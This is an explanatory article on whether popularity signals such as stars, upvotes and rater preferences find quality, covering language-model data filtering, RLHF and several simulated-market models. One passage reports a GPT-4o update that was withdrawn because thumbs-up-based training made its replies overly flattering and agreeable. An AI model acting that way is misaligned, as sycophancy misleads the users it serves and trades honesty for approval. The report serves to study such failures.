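# Does ranking by popularity find the best model outputs and training data? The role of exploration cost

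## What popularity, quality and exploration cost mean

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to decide which web pages and code a model should learn from, and later which of its answers to encourage. Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers often rely on other people's judgements, such as stars on a code repository, upvotes on a forum answer, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. This practice assumes that what people have approved of is good. Whether that is true depends largely on the exploration cost, which is what people give up to try options that are not yet popular.

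On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote answers up or down, and the answers with the highest scores appear first. Suppose a programming question has an old answer that one reader in ten would upvote. A thousand people have read it, so it has about 100 votes. Somebody then posts a better answer, which four readers in ten would upvote. It starts with zero votes at the bottom of the page, and if only ten people scroll that far, it gets about four. The next thousand readers also see the old answer first, and the gap widens because few of them scroll down far enough to rate the better one.

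Real voters behave somewhat like this. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes and about five million posts from 250 Stack Exchange communities. An answer's place in the list and its share of the words on the page both helped to predict whether people voted for it, and such cues predicted votes better as the number of answers grew. Voters were also more likely to pick an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the text was the same. The cues may predict votes better when there are more answers because people read less carefully, or because late voters differ from early ones. The data could not separate these two explanations.

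### Popularity, approval and exposure

Popularity here means how often people have chosen, starred, upvoted, downloaded or preferred an item. Approval is a favourable judgement by a person, or by a program that imitates people's judgements. Exposure is the chance that an item is shown to someone who could choose or rate it.

In the example above, popularity is the number of readers multiplied by the share who approve, which gives 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 for the old answer and 10 × 0.4 = 4 for the new one. The vote count therefore depends on exposure as well as approval. Dividing votes by readers would put the new answer ahead, but ten readers are a small sample. To get a more reliable estimate, a site would have to send more people to the bottom of the page, where many of the answers they found would be poor.

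Exploration cost is the attention, labels or computation needed to try an option that is not already popular. For a forum reader, it is attention. For a company that hires people to compare chatbot answers, it is labels, and for a laboratory that has to train a model on a data set to learn whether the data are any good, it is computation. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) includes this cost as a parameter in a simulated market. It describes a trade-off between judging an item on its merits, which is accurate but takes effort, and going by popularity, which is easier but less accurate.

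### Why quality is hard to pin down

Quality is how good an item is, apart from its popularity. Some items can be checked, such as a program against its tests or a sum against the correct answer. Songs, essays and advice have no such check, and Ciampaglia and colleagues observe that quality in cultural markets depends on subjective notions such as beauty and novelty. People use download counts and follower numbers as proxies for quality largely because they are easy to collect.

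Their working definition of quality, a common one, is the probability that a user selects an item without being able to see how popular it is. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, instead define quality by the text itself, such as how well an answer addresses the question or how well it is written, regardless of its position on the page.

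The two definitions can rank the same answers differently. Hiding the vote counts stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't remove preferences they share. If most people, each judging alone, prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer has higher quality under the working definition but lower quality under any definition that includes truth. People's preferences can also change over time and with how a page presents the options, so quality measured by free choice depends partly on the setting.

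Popularity can go wrong in two ways. It can amplify early chance, as when the old answer keeps its lead because it came first. Exploration corrects the count once enough people have read the neglected answer. Approval can also measure something other than quality, such as confidence or length. Exploration can't correct that, because more votes only make the estimate of that other trait more precise.

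### Average quality and faithfulness

Even when quality is known, there are two ways to ask whether popularity has found it. Average quality is the mean quality of the items people chose, with each item weighted by how often they chose it. If item *i* has quality q_i and people have chosen it p_i times, then

average quality = Σ p_i q_i / Σ p_i

Faithfulness is how closely the popularity ranking matches the quality ranking. Ciampaglia and colleagues measure it with Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the fraction that they put in opposite orders (ties need a small correction). A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

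Take three answers and two possible histories of 100 choices each:

| Answer | Quality | Choices in history 1 | Choices in history 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4 | 35 |
| B | 0.88 | 90 | 33 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | 32 |
| Average quality | | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness | | −0.33 | 1.00 |

In history 1, nearly everyone chose B, which is almost as good as A, the best of the three answers. Average quality is therefore high, but the ranking is poor because A comes last. In history 2, the ranking is perfect, but almost a third of the choices went to a bad answer.

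Which measure matters depends on how the answers are used. Someone who only wants a decent answer does better in history 1. In history 1, a developer who keeps the two most popular answers as training data would keep C and throw A away.

### How developers make a language model, and where popularity enters

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one large base model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with state governors, lists of dates and other fragments of web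 text.

Popularity can also affect which text is chosen before this training begins. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) collected code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work, and required each repository to have at least 10 stars as a first quality filter. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, so the filter removes good repositories that few people have come across as well as bad ones.

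Votes can also influence data selection indirectly, through a classifier trained partly on upvoted text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained a small classifier to tell text its researchers considered high-quality from ordinary web pages. In one version, half of the 200,000 positive examples came from a collection of instructions and answers. The other half came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with each post paired with its top-scoring answer by up- and downvotes. Such a classifier can score any web page, including pages nobody has voted on. *Olmo 3* (2025) followed this recipe, added chatbot conversations to the positive examples, and sorted the web text on each topic into twenty tiers by score. A page can pass this kind of filter without being popular, so bad luck with early readers harms it less, but any odd taste among the forum's voters can affect which text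 is selected from the entire web.

Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining. The model learns from examples of good answers and picks up the question-and-answer format. Developers can then train it on preferences. Raters compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use this preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses as the raters would.

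The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. During training, developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. Here it would be 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unlikely choice changes the scores more.

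The formula gives each response a single score for all raters, so a 73% preference for A over B may mean either that everybody slightly prefers A, or that about three quarters of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The reward can also come from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It was part of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because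 the model's responses had become too flattering and agreeable.

Labels from paid raters are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches.

Developers use human preferences for only some parts of training. In the eight-stage recipe of *Rufus-Air* (2026), RLHF comes last and shapes open-ended quality, where no hard check exists. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent tasks whose results a program can verify. Human approval therefore has the most influence where correctness is hardest to check, which is also where mistaken approval is hardest to notice. Popularity can play a role even in mathematics. When nobody has the answer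 key, developers may sample many answers to one problem from the same model and treat the most frequent as correct, using the model's own outputs as votes.

### Three questions to ask of any popularity signal

Stars, upvotes, clicks and pairwise votes come from very different settings. Three questions help to compare them.

1. Do the people who choose see what others chose before them?
2. Does past popularity decide which options reach them?
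3. Does their approval measure quality?

On Stack Exchange, a score appears beside each answer and also sets its place in the list. Burghardt and colleagues separated these two influences in a 2019 experiment. They asked paid online workers to pick the best answers to questions from a forum for learners of English. Some workers saw answers in random order with no scores. Others saw invented scores, with the answers sorted to match. When there were eight answers to choose from, workers in both groups favoured the top of the list. Once the researchers controlled for position, the visible scores had a negligible effect, though workers who saw scores relied more on position. The order of the list therefore deserves at least as much attention from site designers as the displayed scores.

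Checking whether approval measures quality requires a standard independent of the votes, such as a test that a program must pass or an expert's fact-check.

Unlike forum readers, people who rate model answers typically see a prompt and two responses with no tally of earlier votes, so those votes cannot sway them directly. Earlier ratings influence later ones mainly through the responses raters see, which depend on the model being trained. Lambert reports that developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from the current model or its close relatives, because such data train it better. In long conversations, the exchange normally continues from the reply the rater chose, so a single vote determines what the rater sees next.

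*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast version of the loop, with a large reward model standing in for human raters. In the basic online method, the policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulated rater compares two of them, picked at random. After every 64 prompts, the algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy, and the new policy writes the next responses. If the policy almost never writes a certain kind of answer, that kind will rarely be in a comparison, so raters will rarely have a chance to prefer it. If raters like the answers they do see, the policy produces more of the same, and later comparisons contain fewer alternatives. Winning a comparison also shows only that a response was preferred to one other, and both may be poor.

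A reward model scores text by its features, so it can give a high score to a new kind of answer the first time the policy writes one, whereas a new forum post starts with zero votes. But the model extrapolates that score from raters' comparisons of other answers, and the score is least reliable for kinds of answer that raters have never seen.

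## A simulated market in which choices mix popularity and quality

In the Stack Exchange example, the better answer stayed behind because few readers scrolled down to it. Ciampaglia and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated market of 1,000 items, varying how much people relied on popularity and how far down the ranking they looked. Some reliance on popularity raised the average quality of what people chose, but only when they looked a moderate distance down the ranking. When they looked much further down, or hardly looked below the top, average quality was highest if they ignored popularity.

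### How the model works

Every item has a fixed quality, a random number between 0 and 1, and starts with a popularity of 1. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses one item.

With probability β, the popularity bias, a user goes by popularity. The model ranks the items by how often earlier users chose them, and the user picks the item at rank r with probability

r^(−α) / H, where H = 1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α)

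Here N is the number of items, and dividing by H makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rank exponent α, which Ciampaglia and colleagues call the exploration cost, sets how steeply exposure falls with rank. At α = 0, every item has the same chance of being picked. At α = 1, the top item is ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth, and at α = 2 it is a hundred times as likely. In a market of 1,000 items, the top item gets 0.1% of popularity choices at α = 0, 13% at α = 1, 61% at α = 2 and 83% at α = 3.

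With probability 1 − β, the user goes by quality and picks item i with probability

q_i / Q, where Q = q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N

The chosen item's popularity then rises by one, the model updates the ranking, and the next user arrives. Only quality choices add information about quality to the market. Popularity choices just pass on what is already in the ranking, including its mistakes.

The rank rule comes from *Scale-free network growth by ranking* (2006), in which Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer modelled how networks such as the web grow. They proposed it because people often know which of two things is more popular without knowing by how much. They found that clicks on search results fit the rule with α = 1.6. That figure probably overstates the effect of position alone, since search engines try to put the most relevant pages first, and people would click on those more often anyway. Ciampaglia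 and colleagues also cite a study of how people scroll through social media feeds. According to an editor's note on the news report by Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, its authors retracted the study in January 2019 because of a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling, but its main results still hold.

### The two extremes

Two cases have simple answers. At β = 0, everyone goes by quality, so an item's share of the choices is q_i / Q. Multiplying each share by the item's quality and adding up gives

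average quality = (sum of q_i²) / (sum of q_i)

For qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean of q² is 1/3 and the mean of q is 1/2, so the average quality, which is their ratio, is 2/3. Popularity comes to match quality exactly, so faithfulness approaches 1. The average quality is well short of 1 because these users are not very selective. When choosing by quality, they pick an item of quality 0.9 only 1.8 times as often as one of quality 0.5.

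At β = 1, nobody considers quality, so every ordering of the items is equally likely. Faithfulness is therefore 0 on average, and average quality is 1/2, the mean for an item picked at random.

That 1/2 is an average over many runs of the simulation, whereas a real platform gets only one. In a single run with α above 0, some items get ahead by luck and stay there, and the run's average quality depends on which items those are. The equations give a standard deviation between runs of about 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = 2, where one lucky item takes 61% of all choices.

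### What the simulations found

For cases between these extremes, Ciampaglia and colleagues relied mainly on simulation. They ran the market 100 times for each combination of α and β, with 100 million choices in each run.

For α below 1, any popularity bias lowered average quality, so the best setting was β = 0. The same was true at α = 3, although the results were noisier. Near α = 1, the best β was about 0.3, because users with a lower β made too little use of what earlier users had found, while a higher β amplified early luck.

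The possible gain in average quality is modest. If the ranking were perfect, choices made by popularity at α = 1 would have a mean quality of about 0.87. At β = 0.3, the overall average could then be at most 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.73, compared with 0.67 without popularity bias.

Ciampaglia and colleagues also tracked average quality over time at β = 0.6. At α = 1, it kept rising as the ranking improved. At α = 2, it levelled off early at a lower value and varied more between runs, because the ranking settled before there was much evidence about quality.

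Popularity bias always lowered faithfulness, but only slightly unless β was large, and faithfulness dropped sharply to 0 as β reached 1. A 2017 preprint of the paper by Ciampaglia and colleagues explains how faithfulness can stay high while average quality is poor. When α is large, most items never get near the top, so almost all their choices come from users who go by quality, and these items end up in the right order. The mistakes are confined to a few items at the top, which get most of the choices based on popularity.

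Suppose the worst of 1,000 items is ranked first and the other 999 are in the correct order. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so faithfulness is 0.996. But at α = 2 and β = 0.6, average quality is about 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the correct ranking.

The preprint reported a somewhat different optimum. It used 1,000 runs for each setting, each with one million choices instead of 100 million. Average quality was highest at α = 1 with β of about 0.4. Above α = 1, the best β fell as α rose, but some popularity bias still helped, even at α = 3. Since the two versions differ in both the length and the number of runs, it is hard to tell which change moved the optimum. At α = 3, a run's result depends heavily on which single item gets ahead, so an average over 100 runs could easily miss a small benefit. A moderate β is best near α = 1 in both versions, but the finding that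 popularity bias is useless at high α is less certain.

### An example with five items

This example has five items with qualities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Users who choose by quality pick items with a mean quality of 0.66. The table shows the results for users who choose by popularity, first with the items in the right order and then with the first and third items swapped.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
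|---|---|---|---|
| Share of popularity choices going to the top rank | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| Mean quality, correct ranking | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mean quality, first and third items swapped | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At α = 0, the ranking has no effect, and choosing by popularity does worse than choosing by quality. At α = 1, a correct ranking does about as well as choosing by quality. At α = 2, it does much better, but the swap lowers performance by 0.24, twice as much as at α = 1.

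Whether the market corrects the swap also depends on α. Suppose β = 0.3, so that 30% of users choose by popularity. At α = 2, with the 0.5 item in first place and the 0.9 item in third, the 0.9 item gets 27% of all choices and the 0.7 item gets 25%. The 0.9 item therefore moves up to second place, where its share rises to 30%. But the 0.5 item gets 34% in first place, so its lead keeps growing on average. At α = 1, the 0.5 item would get only 27% in first place, against 32% for the 0.9 item in second, and would lose its lead.

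### Why mistakes at the top last

The same comparison works for any two neighbouring items in a market of any size. Suppose a worse item is at rank r and a better one is just below it, at rank r + 1. The worse item gains exposure from its higher rank, and the better item gains quality choices. The wrong order lasts if the first gain is larger:

β × [r^(−α) − (r + 1)^(−α)] / H > (1 − β) × (q_better − q_worse) / Q

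Both sides are shares of all choices. When the left side is larger, the worse item is chosen more often, and its lead tends to grow.

In a market of 1,000 items with α = 1 and β = 0.3, H is about 7.49 and Q is about 500. At the top of the ranking, the left side is 0.3 × (1 − 1/2) / 7.49, or about 0.020. The right side is largest when the two qualities are 1 and 0, and even then it is only 0.7 × 1 / 500, or 0.0014. The exposure gained from first place is about 14 times the largest possible gain from quality. Further down, neighbouring ranks get more similar exposure, and quality begins to matter:

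| Ranks of the two items | Largest quality gap at which the wrong order still lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | any gap |
| 4 and 5 | any gap |
| 5 and 6 | 0.95 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.26 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.07 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.003 |

So even at the setting that Ciampaglia and colleagues found best, no difference in quality is large enough to undo a swap between neighbours in the top five. These figures are calculated from the model's equations, not taken from the simulations.

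In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) proved the general result behind this arithmetic for systems in which an item's chance of being chosen depends on the current ranking. In one of their examples, as in this market, each item has a fixed appeal plus a bonus for its rank. They showed that the ranking in such a system eventually stops changing. A ranking without ties can be final only if each item in it is more likely to be chosen than the one below it. If every item always has some chance of being chosen, any ranking that meets this condition could become final, whatever the starting point. Running the simulation for longer would therefore not reliably correct the top of the ranking.

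However, some of these final rankings are very unlikely. At β = 0.3, the first user picks an item from the worst tenth of the market only 3.7% of the time, because most users go by quality from the start. Early leaders are usually better than average, which helps explain why moderate popularity bias can be useful even though the leaders may never change.

The condition also helps to explain the early convergence at α = 2. With β = 0.6, swaps between neighbours in the top ten last whatever the quality gap, at either value of α. But at α = 1 the top ten get only 39% of popularity choices, and most of the rest go to items whose order can still change to reflect quality. At α = 2 the top ten get 94%, so improvements lower in the ranking barely affect the average.

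An approximate formula in the 2018 paper does not capture this effect. It predicted a second peak in average quality where α and β are both high, but the simulations did not show one. The formula assumes that popularity bias scatters items around their correct ranks by an amount that depends only on β. It does not account for items that take an early lead and stay at the top.

A larger catalogue makes the problem worse. Each item's share of the quality choices shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of items, while the top item's share of the popularity choices shrinks much more slowly at α = 1. With a million items and β = 0.3, no quality gap, however large, would undo a swap between adjacent items in roughly the top 120. An optimum found with 1,000 items may therefore not hold for a platform with millions.

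### How much depends on the model's assumptions

In this model, "low exploration cost" means that users who go by popularity pick almost at random. It does not mean, as one might expect, that people examine more items and so choose better ones. At α = 0, choices based on popularity have a mean quality of 1/2, so the overall average is 2/3 − β/6, which falls as β increases.

In a large market with α below 1, popularity choices from a perfect ranking have a mean quality of 1 / (2 − α). This exceeds 2/3, the average without popularity bias, only when α is above 1/2. For any smaller α, popularity bias has to reduce average quality, even with a perfect ranking, because the model replaces fairly informed choices with nearly random ones. Between 1/2 and 1, an accurate enough ranking could in principle help, though Ciampaglia and colleagues report no benefit there. The harm they found at low α is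 therefore weak evidence about people who have plenty of attention. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) keeps the rank rule but lets each user compare several items and take the best.

The harm at high α is better supported, since it comes from early leaders keeping their exposure. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) presents a separate model of search engines that also has a turning point at α = 1. Below that value, two websites that look equally good to users end up with equal traffic, whatever their initial ranking, while above it the ratio between their visits grows.

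How ties are ranked also matters, because all the items start out tied. The paper defines an item's rank as the number of items chosen at least as often, so after the first choice one item is at rank 1 and the other 999 are at rank 1,000. But the paper also states that if n items share rank r, the next rank is r + n, which would put the other 999 at rank 2. At α = 1, the next user who goes by popularity would choose the same item about 50% of the time under the first rule and 0.2% under the second. The rule doesn't change which rankings can last, but it could change how often luck determines which one results.

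The market has a fixed set of items that all start equally popular, whereas new songs, papers and forum answers keep arriving on real platforms. In *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*, Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018) used the same two ways of choosing in a network that grew to 10,000 items, where each new item linked to six existing ones. The correlation between popularity and quality fell more or less steadily as α rose, with no peak near 1. Older items had an advantage because they had more time to collect links.

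Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing peak to growth. But they also used a different measure and a more unequal spread of quality, so their result does not directly contradict the peak in average quality. They corrected for growth by comparing each item's popularity with that of items of similar age. At α = 1 and β = 0.7, this raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.35. When α was above 1, even a random ranking produced a higher correlation than the age-adjusted ranking, which was still better at making the best items popular.

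They also fitted their model to citations among 1,615 physics papers on networks. The best match was α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, well below the α of 1.6 for search clicks. The fit was loose, with an average error of about three citations per paper when the average paper had about five. They also used age-adjusted citations as a stand-in for quality, though these are themselves a measure of popularity. The two estimates of α fall on either side of the range where popularity helped in the simulations, so they don't show that real markets fall within that range.

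Each item in the model has one quality, the same for everybody, whereas *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023) simulated users with different preferences. Given enough users, ranking by popularity served them better than ranking at random, and ranking by quality did best. Popularity rankings also led to a few items dominating and varied more from run to run, so chance still matters when tastes differ.

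In this model, users who choose by quality respond to an item's true quality without having to try it first. The model also makes the platform's problem easier than it is in real life. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate α from how engagement falls with position, then adjust β to maximize average quality. To do that, a real platform would have to separate the effect of quality from the effects of position and popularity.

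Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, show why a platform may be unable to identify the better item from users' choices. In their model, an item's quality, popularity and position add up to a score that determines how likely a user is to choose it. The platform sees only the choices. Suppose two items appear in equally good positions. One gets 0.6 from quality and 0.2 from popularity, and the other gets 0.2 from quality and 0.6 from popularity. Users choose both equally often, so the platform can't tell which is better.

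Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that no ranking method can solve this problem in general. A platform that treats popular items as good ones can keep losing value with every user, however much data it collects. But if popularity and quality vary separately enough, the platform can tell them apart. For that case, they designed a method that ranks uncertain items optimistically, so more users see them. Its average loss per user shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate. The exploration limits the harm from people's taste for popular items but doesn't change that taste.

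## A market in which users compare a few items and pick the best

In Ciampaglia and colleagues' simulated market, each user chose by either popularity or quality. Real shoppers often use both. For example, someone who wants a programming book looks at a few titles from a long list and buys the one that seems best. Gaeta and colleagues modelled this behaviour and found that even a small amount of comparison can align the popularity ranking with quality. The amount needed depends on how strongly popularity determines what users see.

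### How the model works

The market has N items with a fixed order of quality. Each user sees K items drawn at random, and as before, the chance of drawing the item at rank r is proportional to r^(−α). The user picks the best of the K items, its popularity rises by one, and the next user arrives. At K = 1, users have nothing to compare, so quality has no effect and any ranking can result.

The mathematics is simplest if the same item can come up more than once among the K draws. Number the items from 1 (the worst) to N (the best), and let s_i be the chance that a single draw gives item i or a worse one. Item i wins if all K draws give item i or something worse, but not if all of them give something worse. Its chance of winning is therefore

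b_i = s_i^K − s_(i−1)^K

As in the earlier market, a ranking can last only if each item is more likely to be chosen than the one below it. Gaeta and colleagues call such a ranking stable and show that the market always reaches one. The correct ranking is stable whenever K is at least 2, but other rankings may be stable too. K_min is the smallest K at which the correct ranking is the only stable one.

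### Four items at α = 1

With four items and α = 1, a single draw picks the item in first place 48% of the time, and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. Suppose the second-best item is in first place and the best item is second. With K = 2, the best item wins if at least one draw picks it, which has probability 1 − 0.76², or about 42%. The second-best item wins if neither draw picks the best item and at least one picks the second-best, which has probability 0.76² − 0.28², or about 50%. The second-best item therefore wins more often and stays in first place.

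With K = 3, the best item wins with probability 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%, compared with 42% for the second-best. The best item therefore overtakes the second-best, and K_min for this market is 3.

At K = 2, the only stable orders are the correct ranking and the ranking with the top two items swapped. Gaeta and colleagues traced where each of the 24 possible starting orders leads if the chances of winning under one order determine the next. Twelve lead to the correct ranking and eight to the swapped one. The remaining four lead to an order in which the second-best and third-best items tie, but the paper's simulations never settled there.

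### How much comparison users need

In most cases, the swap at the very top is the last error to disappear as K grows, so finding K_min only requires checking that swap. Let p_1 and p_2 be the chances that a single draw gives the item in first or second place. The best item overtakes from second place if

2(1 − p_2)^K ≤ 1 + (1 − p_1 − p_2)^K

K_min is the smallest K that satisfies this condition. Solving it for different markets gives these values:

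| Items in the catalogue | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | about 820 | 15 | 5 |

When α is 0, comparing two items is always enough. When α is above 0 and at most 1, K_min grows without limit as the catalogue grows, and Gaeta and colleagues call this the harmful regime. When α is above 1, K_min stays below a bound that depends on α but not on the size of the catalogue.

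However, the harmful regime covers very different cases. At α = 0.5, K_min grows roughly with the square root of the catalogue size, and nobody will compare 820 items. At α = 1, it grows only logarithmically, and a careful shopper might well compare 15.

Mild popularity bias can keep the best item from ranking first because users rarely compare the two best items directly. In a large catalogue with K = 2, each of them usually appears beside a weaker item and beats it, so the one that users see more often wins more often, even if it is slightly worse. At α = 0, users see both equally often, so the rare direct comparisons decide their order. When α is high, the top few items appear together so often that users usually get to compare the best one with its closest rivals.

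That last point depends on whether an item can appear twice. If it can, at very high α nearly all K draws give the current leader, and K_min rises without limit as α increases. If the K items must all be different, which is more realistic, K_min falls to 2. K_min is also generally lower when items can't repeat. At α = 1, K = 3 is enough for up to 19 items, and K = 4 is enough for 50.

If users compare too few items, errors appear first at the top of the ranking. With ten different items, α = 1 and K = 2, there are four stable rankings, and they differ only in the order of the best three. In simulations, the wrong rankings turned up about as often as the correct one, even when all items started equally popular.

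The drawback of a high α is that one item can win almost every time. At α = 2 and K = 5, the best of 1,000 items wins about 99% of the time, and the other 999 share the remaining 1%. At α = 0 and K = 2, the best item wins only 0.2% of the time.

### Users who simply take the bestseller

Some users skip the comparison and take whatever is currently most popular. Even a few of them can keep the wrong item in first place. At α = 0, the best and second-best items do equally well against everything else. The best item's only advantage comes from rounds in which a user sees both, and the chance of that is K(K − 1) / (N(N − 1)). The best item is certain to end up in first place only if the share of bestseller-takers is below

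K(K − 1) / (N(N − 1) + K(K − 1))

For K = 2, this limit is about 2% with 10 items and 0.02% with 100. If 1% of users take the bestseller without comparing in a market of 100 items, any item in the better half could remain the bestseller indefinitely. Average quality would hardly suffer, since the other 99% still compare items, but the bestseller could be far from the best item.

When α is above 0, the users who compare items can still correct the ranking as long as fewer than half of all users automatically take the bestseller. At half or more, no value of K is enough, because the bestseller's automatic share is at least as large as the share the best item would get if every other user picked it.

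### Why α near 1 helps in one model and harms in the other

Ciampaglia and colleagues found that some popularity bias raised average quality when α was near 1, a range that Gaeta and colleagues count as part of the harmful regime. The findings differ mainly because Ciampaglia and colleagues looked for the highest average quality, while K_min is about getting the ranking exactly right.

The four-item market shows how far apart these standards can be. Here quality is scored from 1 for the worst item to 4 for the best, and K = 2:

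| | α = 0, correct ranking | α = 1, correct ranking | α = 1, top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best item's share of wins | 44% | 73% | 42% |
| Second-best item's share | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Average quality | 3.13 | 3.64 | 3.33 |

At α = 1, the market can get stuck with the wrong leader, yet its users still end up with better items on average than at α = 0, where the ranking is always correct in the end. Popularity steers users away from the two worst items, which raises the average more than the wrong leader lowers it. K_min also doesn't measure how large a mistake is. If the two best films are almost equally good, swapping them barely affects viewers but still counts as a failure.

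The two models also differ in what users can do. In the earlier model, users who choose by quality pick each item with probability proportional to its quality. In a large market with evenly spread qualities, this has almost the same effect as taking the better of two random items, which is K = 2 at α = 0. Users who choose by popularity compare nothing, so early mistakes last at high α. In the model of Gaeta and colleagues, every user compares items, so a high α can help the best item by putting it next to its closest rivals.

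Their users also never misjudge which of the K items is best. Gaeta and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it probably makes K_min too low for real people, who would need more comparisons to make up for their mistakes. When the researchers modeled differences in taste by giving groups of users different quality rankings, the average quality the market could reach tended to fall as they added groups, because one popularity ranking can't suit everybody.

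Stable rankings may also take a long time to appear. In one simulation with just ten items and three groups of users, market shares levelled off only after about a million choices. In many real markets, the catalogue will have changed long before then.

### Ranking by quality while still showing popularity

In both models, popularity determines what users see. A platform could instead display download counts but sort the list by something else. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) studies this option in a trial-offer market, where people try an item before deciding whether to buy it, such as by listening to a song before downloading it.

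Each item has an appeal A_i, which is how attractive it looks before anyone tries it, and a quality q_i, which is the probability that someone who tries it will buy it. The item's position in the list has a visibility v_i. If d_i people have already bought the item, the chance that the next user tries it is

v_i (A_i + d_i) / Σ v_j (A_j + d_j)

Past purchases therefore affect what people try, but not whether they like it.

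The more purchases an item has, the more people try it, so its sales grow a little like compound interest. The growth rate depends on the item's visibility times its quality, v_i × q_i. Suppose a song of quality 0.5 is ahead of one of quality 0.6, and visibility is 0.8 in the first position and 0.4 in the second. If the platform sorts by popularity, the leader's growth rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the better song's is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the leader pulls further ahead. If the platform sorts by quality, the better song's rate is 0.48 and the other's is 0.20, so the better song eventually overtakes.

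Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that when the platform sorts by quality, the best item's market share approaches 100%, whatever the items' initial appeal, although this may take a long time. Ignoring chance, if the worse song in the example started with 100 times as many purchases as the better one, its count would grow about 27-fold before the better song caught up.

The researchers simulated 50 songs competing for 20,000 listens and repeated each set-up 400 times. When the platform sorted by quality, the best song always had the most downloads, and its total varied little between runs, but when it sorted by downloads, the results were highly unpredictable. The contrast was especially clear when the researchers gave the best songs the least appeal.

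Sorting by quality can reduce sales at first. Van Hentenryck and colleagues give an example with three products in which the best one has very little appeal. Putting it first yields 0.458 expected purchases from the first visitor, compared with 0.463 for the ordering that maximizes immediate sales. But over two visitors it yields 0.975, compared with 0.946, because an early purchase of the best product makes it much more likely to attract the next visitor.

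In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) tested ordering songs to maximize the expected downloads from the next visitor. This ordering accounts for quality, appeal, past downloads and position, and it produced substantially more downloads than sorting by popularity. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014), explains that a popularity-sorted list uses the download counts twice, in the displayed numbers and in the order. Ordering by expected downloads could still miss the best song if that song had poor appeal.

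### How strongly people respond to the counts

These results assume that an item with twice as many purchases as another attracts twice as many trials when their appeal and position are the same. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) varies the strength of this response by making the chance of a trial proportional to v_i d_i^ρ, where ρ is the strength of the signal. A platform could use ρ = 0.5, for instance, by displaying the square root of the number of purchases.

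If the order of the list is fixed and ρ is below 1, the market shares always settle at the same values, in proportion to (v_i q_i)^(1/(1−ρ)). For two equally visible songs of quality 0.6 and 0.5, the better song ends up with 59% of the market at ρ = 0.5, 67% at 0.75 and 86% at 0.9. At ρ = 1, it gets the whole market. Above 1, one song usually gets the whole market, but which one depends on the starting conditions and early luck.

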